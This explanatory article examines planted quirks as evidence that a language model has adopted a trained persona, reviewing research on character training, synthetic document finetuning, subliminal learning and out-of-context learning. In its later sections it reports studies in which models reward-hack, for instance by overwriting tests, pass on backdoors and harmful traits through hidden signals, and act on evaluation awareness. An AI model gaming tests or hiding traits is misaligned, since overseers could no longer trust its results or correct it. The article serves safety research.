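# Planted Quirks as Evidence That a Language Model Has Taken On a Trained Persona

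## Trained personas and the idea of a planted marker

A planted quirk, or marker, is an arbitrary, harmless trait that developers write into a language model's training data so that they can look for it afterwards. The data describe a character that the developers want the model to have, and most of the description concerns important traits, such as honesty or a willingness to accept correction. The quirk is useful because it is unimportant. If it appears later in ordinary use, it probably came from the data, and this may be a sign that the model took on the rest of the character too. How strong a sign it is depends on how a language model comes to have a character.

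### From many speakers to one Assistant

A large language model starts out as a predictor of text. In pretraining, developers train it on a large collection of books, news articles, forum threads and program code until it is good at predicting what comes next. Much of that text has people in it. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, the model needs something like a picture of how Obama talks, and to continue a quarrel on a forum, it needs one for each person involved. A persona is a character of this sort, with traits, values and a manner, that a language model can speak and act as. *The persona selection model*, a short piece for general readers from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compares personas with Hamlet. People can sensibly discuss what Hamlet wants and believes although he isn't real, and they are discussing him, not the system that produces his lines.

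A model fresh from pretraining (a base model) can play many personas and has no default. To turn it into a chat assistant, developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and let the model write the Assistant's lines. A base model can already do this to some extent. Developers then train it further, in a phase called post-training, until the Assistant's lines are reliably helpful and accurate. The Assistant is the persona that a chat model presents to users by default, but post-training does not remove the other personas. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes models as only loosely tethered to the Assistant, and some conversations pull them away from it.

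### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that post-training refines a character the model could already more or less play, and that this character's traits then explain most of what users see. They credit the general idea to earlier writers and describe their own contribution as naming it and collecting the evidence.

Stated formally, *the persona selection model* makes four claims. Pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example then serves as evidence about the Assistant. When developers train on an input *x* and a response *y*, hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer *x* with *y* gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation continue to affect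 which version of the Assistant appears. To predict what the finished product will do, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

This is Bayes' rule with personas as the hypotheses. Writing *h* for a hypothesis about the Assistant,

P(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *h*) × P(*h*)

Suppose the model starts out evenly split between an Assistant that admits its mistakes and one that covers them up. In a training example, a user points out a wrong date and the Assistant admits the error. If the candid character would reply that way nine times in ten and the evasive one only once in ten, the odds move from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of the candid character. Real training moves in much smaller steps, and Marks and colleagues think the strict claim that finetuning consists only of this kind of updating is somewhat too strong for the evidence. The idea is still useful as a rough guide to the direction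 of change.

Marks and colleagues also have larger doubts, including about how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. They describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is a "masked shoggoth", an alien creature behind a friendly mask, which has its own aims and plays the Assistant only to serve them. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims. In between, post-training might build a simple switch that picks whichever persona keeps users engaged, even though no persona has engagement as a goal. Marks and colleagues don't claim to know which view is right.

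The three authors are also unsure whether their account will last. The personas come from pretraining, so a model that goes through much longer post-training could end up less like any of them. Developers scaled up post-training substantially during 2025, and the authors did not find their account a worse guide by the end of the year, though they call this judgement intuitive.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that stories about human characters changed the Assistant, which may conflict with the account in *the persona selection model*. In the comments under the latter on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that most of the supporting results were already known, and that most of them could have been explained just as plausibly had they come out the other way. Marks replied that several of the results would be very hard to explain in reverse, and the reader more or less agreed about one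 of them. The reader's request for surprising predictions made in advance still seems fair. Planted quirks come closer to meeting it than most evidence does, because experimenters choose the quirk before they train the model.

### Training a character on purpose

Developers use character training to give the Assistant particular traits and values. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, contrasts it with instructing a model to act a certain way, which works surprisingly well but is not stable. Character training changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), so the character is present in every conversation. It needs no special algorithm. Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, had already remarked that a personality is easy to imprint, and that the hard part is producing data that match what the developer intended.

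Some developers first write down the character they want a model to have. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes at length the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic concedes in the preface that the model's behaviour may not always match the text. Developers must then work out how to train a model to behave as such a document describes.

The standard tool is supervised finetuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce example responses, usually in chat format. However, examples of good behaviour underspecify the principles behind it. In the chat about the wrong date, a candid assistant would admit the error, but so would an assistant that gives way whenever anybody objects, and a thousand similar chats would not show which one the model had learned to be. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) identifies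 this problem and proposes teaching the model the principles, and the reasons for them, before training it on the demonstrations.

Midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and chat training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines it as continuing to train a base model on documents that look like pretraining text, have no user or assistant turns, and contain facts, rules or motivations meant to influence the model's later behaviour. The documents are usually synthetic, meaning another language model wrote them. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is further training on such documents, which describe a fact or a character as if it were part of the world. Because SDF is a method rather than a stage, one training run can be both midtraining and SDF.

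A model can learn a great deal about a character from documents without coming to behave like it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, name this as a key risk of SDF, since the model may memorise its constitution and recite it without error but answer and act differently. Baines and colleagues describe models in roughly that condition, which still profess the motivation from their midtraining but make choices that follow a different one. Asking a model about its values is therefore a weak test. Watching what it does is better, but good conduct has many possible sources. A chat model may admit a mistake because of the new documents, because of earlier training, or because polite people in its pretraining text tend to do so.

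### An assistant that likes otters

A quirk might help here. A developer who wants an assistant that is candid about its mistakes might generate several thousand documents about such an assistant, including a newspaper profile, a forum post by a satisfied customer, an engineer's reminiscences and a short story. In all of them, the assistant promptly admits its mistakes and also compares things to otters. For example, it says a badly organised spreadsheet is like an otter that has put down its favourite stone and can't remember where.

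After training, a user who doesn't know about these documents asks the model how to fix a dripping tap. The reply gives instructions for changing the washer and compares a good washer's grip to an otter holding its neighbour's paw in a current, though the question had nothing to do with otters.

The otter comparisons are the marker (some papers say "tracer"). Candour about mistakes is a value-laden trait, meaning one that bears on right conduct. Uptake is the rise in how often the trained model shows a trait, compared with a control model that did not get the trait from its data. Uptake of the otters is easy to measure, since anyone can count otters. The developer cares about uptake of candour and hopes to learn about it from the count. The reasoning goes like this:

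1. Without the character data, the model would not have made the otter comparisons.
2. The comparisons appear in ordinary use, so the model applies the character to itself: it produces the Assistant's lines as the lines of the character in the documents.
3. A model learns a character as a unit, so uptake of the otters indicates uptake of the candour.

If all three premises hold, the mention of an otter in the plumbing advice is evidence that the model will admit when its plumbing advice is wrong. Any one premise can be false even if the other two are true.

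*Story Imprinting* gives the standard reason for picking odd traits: when a model adopts a nonsensical habit, the habit must have come from the content of the training text and not from a side effect of finetuning. By that standard, otters are a middling choice. They are popular on the internet, and finetuning on several thousand whimsical documents might make a model more whimsical in general and lead it to mention more animals of every kind. Some of the otters would then have appeared even if the documents had never mentioned one.

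Even if the quirk comes from the documents, it doesn't follow that the model applies the character to itself. Training may only have made the word "otter" more likely everywhere, so that a villain in a story or the writer of a complaint letter makes the same comparisons as the Assistant. Or the model may have learned about the character as someone other than itself, and imitate it when something in the conversation prompts it to. Kutasov and colleagues give some reason to take this second possibility seriously. They observed that a model trained on documents about Claude can give different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and they took the difference as a sign that the model has not fully attached to the Claude persona.

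The claim that a character comes as a unit matters most and is the hardest to check, though it has some support. Askell and Carlsmith report Anthropic's present understanding that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model's understanding of who Claude is. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, hoping that with a detailed enough picture of the character, finetuning on some of its traits would bring out all of them. A commenter under *the persona selection model* offered a thought experiment in which documents describe an assistant, John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach. If developers then train the model to like the beach, it should also become more likely to say it loves football, because they are partly training it to be John.

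Candour, unlike John's tastes, sometimes has serious drawbacks, though. An otter comparison also leaves the odds between a candid Assistant and an evasive one at 1:1. It is about equally probable from either, since nothing in the books and forums of pretraining connects otters with admitting mistakes. Only the synthetic documents connect the two traits, and only if the model has learned from them that one particular character has both. Because the quirk is arbitrary, it is good evidence of where a trait came from but gives no independent reason to expect honesty to come with it. A model could make frequent otter comparisons and still hide its mistakes. It could also become candid and never mention an otter, so a count of zero would not show that the training had failed.

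Even a developer who accepts all three premises would still have questions about a trait's depth and breadth. Depth is how firmly the model holds the trait, including whether the trait guides action as well as talk, survives a user who argues against it, and persists through later training. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that similar behaviour can mask large differences in how far a persona has changed a model internally. Breadth is how many kinds of situation, unlike those in the training data, the trait appears in. An assistant that talks about otters while explaining a tap may leave them out of its notes when it is repairing software on its own, and the developer would still want to know whether those notes mention any bug it introduced.

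## What makes a trait a usable marker

Before treating a model's quirk about otters as evidence that it has also learned candour, a developer must show that the character data caused the quirk. This requires a quirk with few other possible causes and a second model, trained without the quirk, for comparison. Even these are not quite enough, because a model can also pick up a quirk from text that never mentions it.

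### Six requirements and five candidates

A good marker meets six requirements:

- It is rare in models that have not had the character training. A habit that already turns up in a third of replies leaves less room for a rise.
- It is easy to detect. Two people counting it in the same hundred replies should get the same number.
- It is harmless. Apart from the obvious reason, chat models have had a lot of training against harmful behaviour, so a low count for a harmful quirk might only mean that the earlier training held.
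- The intended values do not imply it. A candid assistant will apologise more often than an evasive one, so apologies can't serve as a marker in documents about candour.
- Pretraining text does not already link it to those values. Honesty doesn't imply folksy speech, but fiction has plenty of plain-spoken honest farmers, and a model trained only on candour might start to talk like one.
- Finetuning does not produce it as a side effect, as whimsical documents might produce more animals of every kind.

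Some characters in *Story Imprinting* start talking about bees when somebody tells them not to do something, and this habit comes close to meeting all six criteria. It doesn't follow from helpfulness, and an ordinary assistant that is told "please don't make any edits" does not bring up bees. The trigger also helps distinguish the habit from a general fondness for bees, which would lead a model to mention them whether or not anyone had forbidden anything. Detection takes some care, since a reply may mention bees because the user asked about a garden. The researchers had a language model score each reply from 1 to 10 for how well it matched the quirk, and they discarded replies that had lapsed into story prose. However, if "bees" follows "don't" in thousands of stories, a model could learn to pair the two words without learning anything about a character.

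That doubt is much stronger for a character who opens every reply with "YEAH". The habit is rare and harmless, and a program can count it without error. But *Story Imprinting* gives it as an example of unsurprising transfer, because a model could learn the rule "begin speech with YEAH" by plain copying. A high count would show that the data caused the habit, which is all premise 1 requires. It would be almost no evidence that the model had applied the character to itself.

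Answering English questions in German is just as easy to count, but it requires the ability to write German as well as the disposition to do so. A small model with poor German might take on the character and still reply in English, so a count of zero could reflect either poor German or a failure to take on the character. The developer can distinguish the two by asking the model directly for a reply in German, before and after training. A worse problem is that the quirk is harmful to users who can't read German, and the model's helpfulness training will work against it.

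Other characters in *Story Imprinting* show through body language that they prefer spreadsheets to emotional support. This preference is arguably not neutral, because an assistant that would rather tidy a spreadsheet than comfort someone who has lost a job differs from other assistants in something close to kindness. If the developer wants a warm assistant, the intended values imply the opposite preference. The trait isn't rare either, since a model that must choose between the two tasks will often pick the spreadsheet even without the persona training.

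A favourite animal is an imperfect marker, although researchers have used it more than any other trait to study an effect called subliminal learning, described below. Models already have favourites before any finetuning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found that GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, named the dolphin in 31.8% of its answers and the eagle in 14.0%. Some animals also have a moral reputation, such as the wise owl and the loyal dog. Answers can be hard to count, too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained models to prefer wolves and often got the answer "wolverine", which a program searching for "wolf" misses and which perhaps should count. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that many of their finetuned models answered "Qwen", the model's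 own name, when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the expected animal in replies to everyday requests. They recommend measuring both kinds of response.

### Measuring uptake

Uptake needs a baseline. The right one is a control model, which has had the same training on a control corpus: data made in the same way as the main data, with the marker left out. If *p*_trained and *p*_control are the shares of test replies in which each model shows the marker, then

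U = (*p*_trained − *p*_control) / (1 − *p*_control)

U divides the rise in the marker's rate by the largest rise possible. If the control model shows the marker in 20% of replies and the trained model in 60%, the rate has risen by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80, so U = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. U is 0 when the two models show the marker equally often, 1 when the trained model always shows it, and negative when training made it less frequent. Examiners use the same correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

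It is tempting to save the cost of a second training run and use the untrained model as the baseline. These invented numbers show what can go wrong:

| Marker (all figures invented) | Untrained | Control | Trained | U against untrained | U against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons to otters | 1% | 2% | 51% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Comparisons to any animal | 2% | 40% | 43% | 0.42 | 0.05 |
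| Otter as favourite animal | 20% | 5% | 24% | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The choice of baseline hardly matters for otter comparisons, but it matters a great deal for animal comparisons of any kind. Whimsical documents made the model whimsical with or without otters, so using the untrained model as the baseline means attributing the whole change to the marker. In the favourite-animal case, that baseline instead hid most of the real uptake, because finetuning by itself made the model less likely to name the otter.

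*Story Imprinting* reports a real case of the same kind, though it concerns a moral belief and not a marker. Before finetuning, GPT-4.1 favoured a charity for future generations over another charity with a probability of 16.3%. This rose to 71.8% after finetuning on stories in which characters from elite universities argued for future generations and those from other universities argued for people alive today. It also rose to 69.2% in a control where the researchers assigned the universities at random, so the link between elite universities and future generations explains little of the rise. The formula gives 0.66 against the untrained model and 0.08 against the control.

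It is better to build the control corpus by replacing the otter comparisons with comparisons to a variety of other things, such as kettles and weather, than by deleting them. Deletion would leave drier documents, and the two models would then differ in whimsy as well as in otter comparisons. U also becomes unreliable when the control rate is high. A rise from 95% to 97% gives U = 0.4, although a two-point difference could easily be chance.

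### Owls in the numbers

A control corpus can account for the style of the documents and the side effects of finetuning, but it may not rule out that the model acquired the trait from text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that this can happen.

In their main experiment, they gave a chat model a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) saying that it loved owls. They had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384, and discarded any continuation that broke a strict numbers-only format. Then they finetuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists. The student's training data included neither the system prompt nor the word "owl", yet the student named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. Gisler and colleagues cite an increase of 48 percentage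 points.

Cloud and colleagues compared this student with the original model and with a student trained on numbers the original model produced without a system prompt. This control corpus rules out training on numbers alone as the cause. The effect also occurred with code and written-out reasoning, and with traits unrelated to animals. A teacher with broadly harmful tendencies passed them on through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither language models asked to look for the hidden traits nor the researchers reading examples could reliably find them.

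The effect depended on a shared base model. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (saved model weights).

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why. A simple version, for squared error, goes as follows. Let the student have weights θ and let the teacher have slightly different weights, θ + ε*d*, where *d* is the direction in which its own training moved it. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about ε*Jd*, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. One small training step to close that gap moves the student in the direction ε*J*ᵀ*Jd*. To see whether this is also the teacher's direction, take the inner product with *d*:

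*d*ᵀ(ε*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = ε‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so a step on any input, whether about owls or numbers, moves the student in the teacher's direction or not at all. The argument holds only if both models start from the same weights, because otherwise they would not share the same *J*. It covers one small step and a teacher whose weights have changed, so it does not apply to the owl teacher, which was only given a prompt.

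### What carries the trait

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how traits pass from teacher to student that covers teachers given their trait by a prompt. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the output towards a topic or a mood. The researchers measured the average change that a prompt like "You love cats" makes to the activations and found that this single vector accounted for most of the prompt's effect. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the prompt, the number sequences the teacher wrote passed on almost none of the preference. Students trained on sequences written with the vector in place acquired a closely aligned vector of their own, and cancelling it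 removed more than half of their new preference.

On this account, a steering vector makes a model mention cats more often and also has effects peculiar to that model, such as small changes in which numbers it picks. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the unusual number choices. A student with the same weights can learn to reproduce those choices by acquiring the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a different model, the same number choices would not be linked to cats. The account also fits the failures. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly to Qwen2.5 did not produce the preference, and no student acquired it from numbers. Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains the whole effect, since part of it remained after the vector was removed from the student.

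The effect is not limited to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the form of finetuning used in most of these experiments, which trains a small add-on to the weights. Nief and colleagues had concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA, because they found it strongest at middling ranks (the rank is the size of the add-on) and absent when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues have since shown that the peak at middling ranks came from using one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the smallest add-on gave the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, that student named the cat 87% of the time, against 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. A developer who finds no hidden transfer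 in a small trial therefore can't assume that there will be none in a large run.

A shared base model matters a great deal for transfer but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, worked with small open models and gave every student a matched control. They detected transfer between models with different starting weights, pretraining data, sizes and architectures, but it was usually weak. Among Pythia students that beat every control, the median rise was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model and 0.8 when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data. Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only those frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in Pythia and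 5–36% in OLMo, another model family.

### When the writer of the corpus has the quirk

Number lists are very different from newspaper profiles and short stories about a candid assistant. Gisler and colleagues tested text that was more similar. They prompted a teacher model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences about subjects such as software and microscopes. They kept only the paraphrases that a judge model rated as faithful, and trained a student on 10,000 of them. The student named the dolphin 19.1 points more often than one trained on paraphrases from an unprompted model. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18.1 points. The same method had no significant effect for owls, so the risk that a trait will spread through unrelated text varies by trait.

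The model that writes the corpus must not itself have the quirk. Suppose the model writing the otter documents is fond of otters, and the developer trains another copy of it on them. The fondness could come through in the wording of any document, including one about spreadsheets, so the trained model might compare a washer to an otter's paw without having learned anything about the character. Premise 1 would technically be true, because the corpus would have caused the otter references, but the character in the corpus would not have caused them. A developer can put the test questions to the writer model first, and can choose a writer with a different base model from the one in training.

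Tests may also need to cover related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's hidden trait often raises related traits in the student, sometimes by more than the hidden trait itself. Models that grade replies during training need the same scrutiny as models that write. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait passed to a student through a judge model's scores, but only for some pairs of traits.

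A harder problem is that a writer instructed to portray an otter-loving assistant has otters in its prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers instructed either to love cats or to hate them. When asked about an animal they love, students of the cat-lover named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hater in 39%, against 8% for the original model. The students had mainly picked up the topic rather than the teacher's attitude to it. The result was different for owls, as students of an owl-hater never named the owl as their favourite. It is an open question whether having otters in the writer's prompt leaves a similar trace in ordinary documents.

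The usual control corpus cannot show whether a model picked up the quirk from visible mentions of otters or from a hidden signal in the text, because its writer has no otters in the prompt and the control text therefore lacks both. To separate the two, researchers can give the writer the full otter instructions, delete every passage that mentions an otter, and train a model on what remains. If this model mentions otters more often than the ordinary control does, something other than the visible quirk must have caused the excess. Researchers can also have the writer leave a blank where the animal goes and use a program to fill in "otter" afterwards, as *Story Imprinting* did with the names of universities.

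Using a writer from another model family is sensible but not a complete defence. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) examined datasets of ordinary prose answers that transfer a preference from one family to another even after filtering. Simple text embeddings, which represent the meaning of words as numbers, were enough to identify the topic of the preference. Running the same check on a marker corpus, after removing explicit mentions of the marker, would take little effort.

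Choosing a conditional quirk rather than a favourite animal as the marker probably helps here too. Feng and colleagues note that most studies of hidden transfer, including their own, concern simple preferences. A transferred preference for bees should bring them into all sorts of replies, not just those that follow a prohibition. A conditional quirk is not immune, however, since *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the hidden transfer of backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger. It also reports the transfer of an ability. Students improved at counting letters by up to 32.5 percentage points after training on a skilled teacher's answers to general instructions, but a student with a different base model gained essentially nothing.

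## How a quirk described in documents becomes behaviour

If a model mentions otters when asked about a dripping tap, it has used information from its training that the prompt neither supplies nor asks for. Researchers call this out-of-context learning, in contrast to in-context learning, where a model works from instructions or examples in the prompt. It isn't obvious that a language model should be able to do this, since training on a sentence only has to make that sentence and similar ones more probable. The otter documents also quote some of the assistant's comparisons, which a model might copy, so researchers have to remove every example of the quirk from the training data to test whether description alone is enough.

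### Seven chatbots known only by description

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model would adopt a habit after training only on descriptions of it. They invented seven chatbots, each with an animal's name and a habit. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code, and Quokka responds to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers finetuned base models on descriptions of these habits and checked by hand that no description contained an example. They then gave the model a chatbot's name and a question, and scored whether the reply followed that chatbot's habit. The model had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

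The first attempt failed. After training on 300 copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model followed the right habit in at most 6% of replies, against 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. They then had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways, for example "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. A plausible reason is that a model can fit 300 copies of a sentence by memorising the words, whereas 300 different wordings have only their content in common. Still, 17% is a low average over seven tasks, since a model that always followed one habit and never followed the other six would score 14%.

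Larger models did better, in both the GPT-3 family and Meta's LLaMA-1 family. Part of the improvement is unrelated to out-of-context learning, because small models are also worse at these tasks when the description is in the prompt. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions about as well as the large ones, but they were worse at acting on them. A model that can recite what Pangolin does may still answer in English.

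A harder test required two steps. Some documents described Latent AI as the maker of Pangolin, others described Pangolin as answering in German, and none did both. The prompt then referred only to Latent's assistant. The best model scored 9% overall, although with one wording of the prompt GPT-3 models answered most questions in German, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the two facts. This test is closer to the otter case than the one-step test is, because a user with a dripping tap doesn't name the character in the documents. The model has to connect the assistant in the chat with the assistant in the documents, and then connect that assistant with otters.

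Berglund and colleagues also tried rewarding the habit. They trained LLaMA-7B with a score of up to 1 for a positive film review and a further 10 for writing in German, which the English prompt did not mention. After 500 training steps, a model that had already trained on the descriptions wrote 88% of its replies in German and reached an average score of 9.16. A control model, trained on the same data without the Pangolin documents, never learned to reply in German and levelled off at 0.94. This is good evidence that the descriptions caused the behaviour by making the habit easy to find during training. Once reward had reinforced the habit, however, it no longer depended on the character, and the model tended to reply in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

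### From the quirk back to the name

Models can sometimes also make the inference in reverse, from behaviour to persona. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on questions and answers describing three chatbots: Pangolin; Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then started a conversation in which the model's previous replies showed one of these habits, and asked it to give its name and describe its behaviour.

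After a run of German replies, GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Pangolin. In terms of the persona selection model, it had treated its own earlier replies as evidence about which character was speaking. But it did poorly at identifying the other two characters, and replies full of words beginning with vowels made it less likely to give the correct name, "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini did poorly with all three names. Both models were better at describing the habit than at naming the character that had it.

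In another experiment, Imran and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o in rounds on answers with a growing proportion of words beginning with vowels. The model that had first trained on the descriptions picked up the habit more strongly than one with no earlier finetuning. Part of the gap could be a side effect of the extra training, but the result is consistent with the film-review result, where the descriptions also made a habit easier to learn later. A marker that hardly appears after training on documents might therefore become common after chat training, if the chat examples happen to favour it even slightly.

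### A possible mechanism

What changes inside the network when this happens? Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, argue that the change is often very simple. In one of their tasks, they trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose the cautious option in a variety of invented scenarios, without labelling any option as cautious. The trained model could then identify itself as cautious, which no training example had mentioned. They explain this with a steering vector, as Blank and colleagues did for hidden preferences for cats. The argument runs as follows:

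1. The researchers let finetuning change only one layer of the network, through a LoRA add-on. If *h* stands for the activations at a given token (a word or piece of a word), the add-on contributes an extra term *BAh*, where *A* and *B* are small matrices that training adjusts. Because *h* is different at every token, the extra term could be different every time too.
2. They measured the term at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the 40 terms lay along a single line. In other words, *BAh* ≈ *cv*, where *v* is a fixed vector and only the number *c* varies.
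3. They extracted *v* and added it to the original model without the add-on. On a task about numerical functions, this reproduced much of the effect, though less reliably.
4. They also trained a vector from scratch, with no add-on at all. It generalised as well as ordinary LoRA finetuning or better.
5. When they looked up which words lay closest to the vector for caution, the list included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

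One hypothesis is that pretraining had already given the model a general representation of caution, which many parts of the network use. Training could easily fit the examples by moving the activations towards this representation, but that would also change everything else that depends on it, including the model's descriptions of itself.

This explanation is attractive, but the experiments differ from planting a quirk because the models learned from examples of choices, function outputs and distances between cities rather than from descriptions of a character. It also explains little about conditional quirks, such as talking about bees when somebody forbids something. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a trigger was present. The model did so on new examples of the same kind, but it mostly failed when tested on whether it could report having a trigger, with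 both ordinary LoRA and steering vectors.

If the account holds for markers, it is a problem for premise 2, that the model applies the character to itself. A constant push towards otters would affect everything the model writes, including the threats it writes for a villain. For the tasks about functions and cities, the researchers instead added the vector only where a codename appeared in the prompt. That kind of push could explain why the name Pangolin brings out German, but not why a quirk would appear in a chat about plumbing that contains no codename.

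### Documents about cheating

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a habit that is more worrying to developers than answering in German. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by overwriting the tests that check a program. The researchers generated two sets of documents, one describing a Claude that often hacks its rewards and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of hacking.

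Terms related to reward hacking were about equally common in both sets of documents, so each set serves as a control for the other. This differs slightly from the control recommended above, because it reverses the trait instead of leaving it out, but it still rules out the documents' vocabulary and style as causes. Before this training, the largest model in an internal series hacked in 4.7% of test tasks. The rate rose to 9.1% after training on the documents about a Claude that hacks and fell to 3.5% after training on the other set. A Claude Haiku model started at 4.1% and rose to 7.2% after the first set or fell to 2.9% after the other. However, the second-largest model in the series did not hack more after the documents about hacking, for reasons the researchers could not identify, and the smallest, which had trouble staying on task, did not hack less after the other set.

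These effects are modest given the amount of training text, which was 150 million tokens about the Claude that hacks and 92 million about the one that doesn't, with three passes through each. If the model trained on the second set is the control, uptake in the largest model is about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1. Realistic post-training weakened the effects further.

In the largest model, the documents about a Claude that never hacks reduced hacking but increased the share of replies whose private reasoning aimed at reward, from 0.5% to 2.2%. Some of those documents discuss maximising reward, because they present serving the user as the best way to achieve it. Training can therefore make a model talk more about a subject even as it reduces the related behaviour. Similarly, number lists from a teacher told to hate cats left students fond of cats. If the planted quirk is a habit of comparing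 things to otters, a developer should count those comparisons rather than every mention of otters.

### From one description to 164,470 documents

Researchers have since turned the writing of such documents into a routine. Anthropic now includes SDF, on documents in keeping with Claude's constitution, in the training of Claude itself. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out a pipeline that later studies have adapted. One of these is Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, who used it to teach a marker. They wanted Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to put the section sign, §, in its answer whenever it believed that somebody was testing it. They proceeded in six stages:

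1. **A description of a world.** The researchers wrote an account of an imaginary company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add § to their answers whenever they take a prompt for a test.
2. **Key facts.** They drew 11 facts from the account.
3. **Document types.** For each fact, GPT-4.1 listed 75 kinds of document that might mention it, such as a blog post or an academic paper.
4. **Document ideas.** For each type, it proposed 40 more specific ideas, which makes 33,000 in all.
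5. **Documents.** For each idea, it wrote between one and ten documents, with the number chosen at random. The result was 164,470 documents and about 90 million tokens, or roughly 550 tokens per document.
6. **Finetuning.** The researchers trained Qwen on the whole corpus once, as ordinary text to predict, through a LoRA add-on.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues include one more stage, in which a model criticises and revises every document before training. Revision improved the results only modestly once they had fixed a bug in the drafting stage. Before the fix, the model writing the first drafts never received the description of the world, so some drafts contradicted it, and they reported that revision helped greatly.

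After the six stages, Qwen added § to its answers when it thought it was being tested, but it first reasoned at length about whether the prompt was a test and whether to add the §. Donnelly and colleagues needed a model that would add it without this deliberation, so they trained Qwen further on its own answers, edited to keep § where it belonged and remove the deliberation. The finished model had therefore learned to use § from demonstrations as well as descriptions. A developer who wants to measure the effect of the documents alone should count how often the model uses § before this further training.

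### What raises uptake

Documents can fail to teach a model what they describe. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies how firmly models hold false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, but it also tests which features of the documents matter. In these tests, Claude revised poor drafts with different aims. Making the documents agree with the description of the world and state the fact more directly helped a great deal. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or absent.

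A model can learn to prefer one source over another if the training data include evidence that the source is more reliable. Berglund and colleagues attributed conflicting descriptions of chatbots to two made-up news outlets and included evidence that one outlet was right 75% of the time. The model then recalled that outlet's version for 92% of new chatbots. But a respectable appearance alone seems to add little to a document's influence on the model.

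Variety in the documents matters most when the test is far from their subject matter. Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed only the number of different prompts used to generate them. For direct questions about baking cakes, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as a diverse collection. Diversity made a large difference on indirect tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, where the oven temperature is relevant but not asked about. The tap question is also indirect, so a developer who trains a model on paraphrases may get an enthusiastic yes when asking whether it likes otters, yet never see it mention them in plumbing advice.

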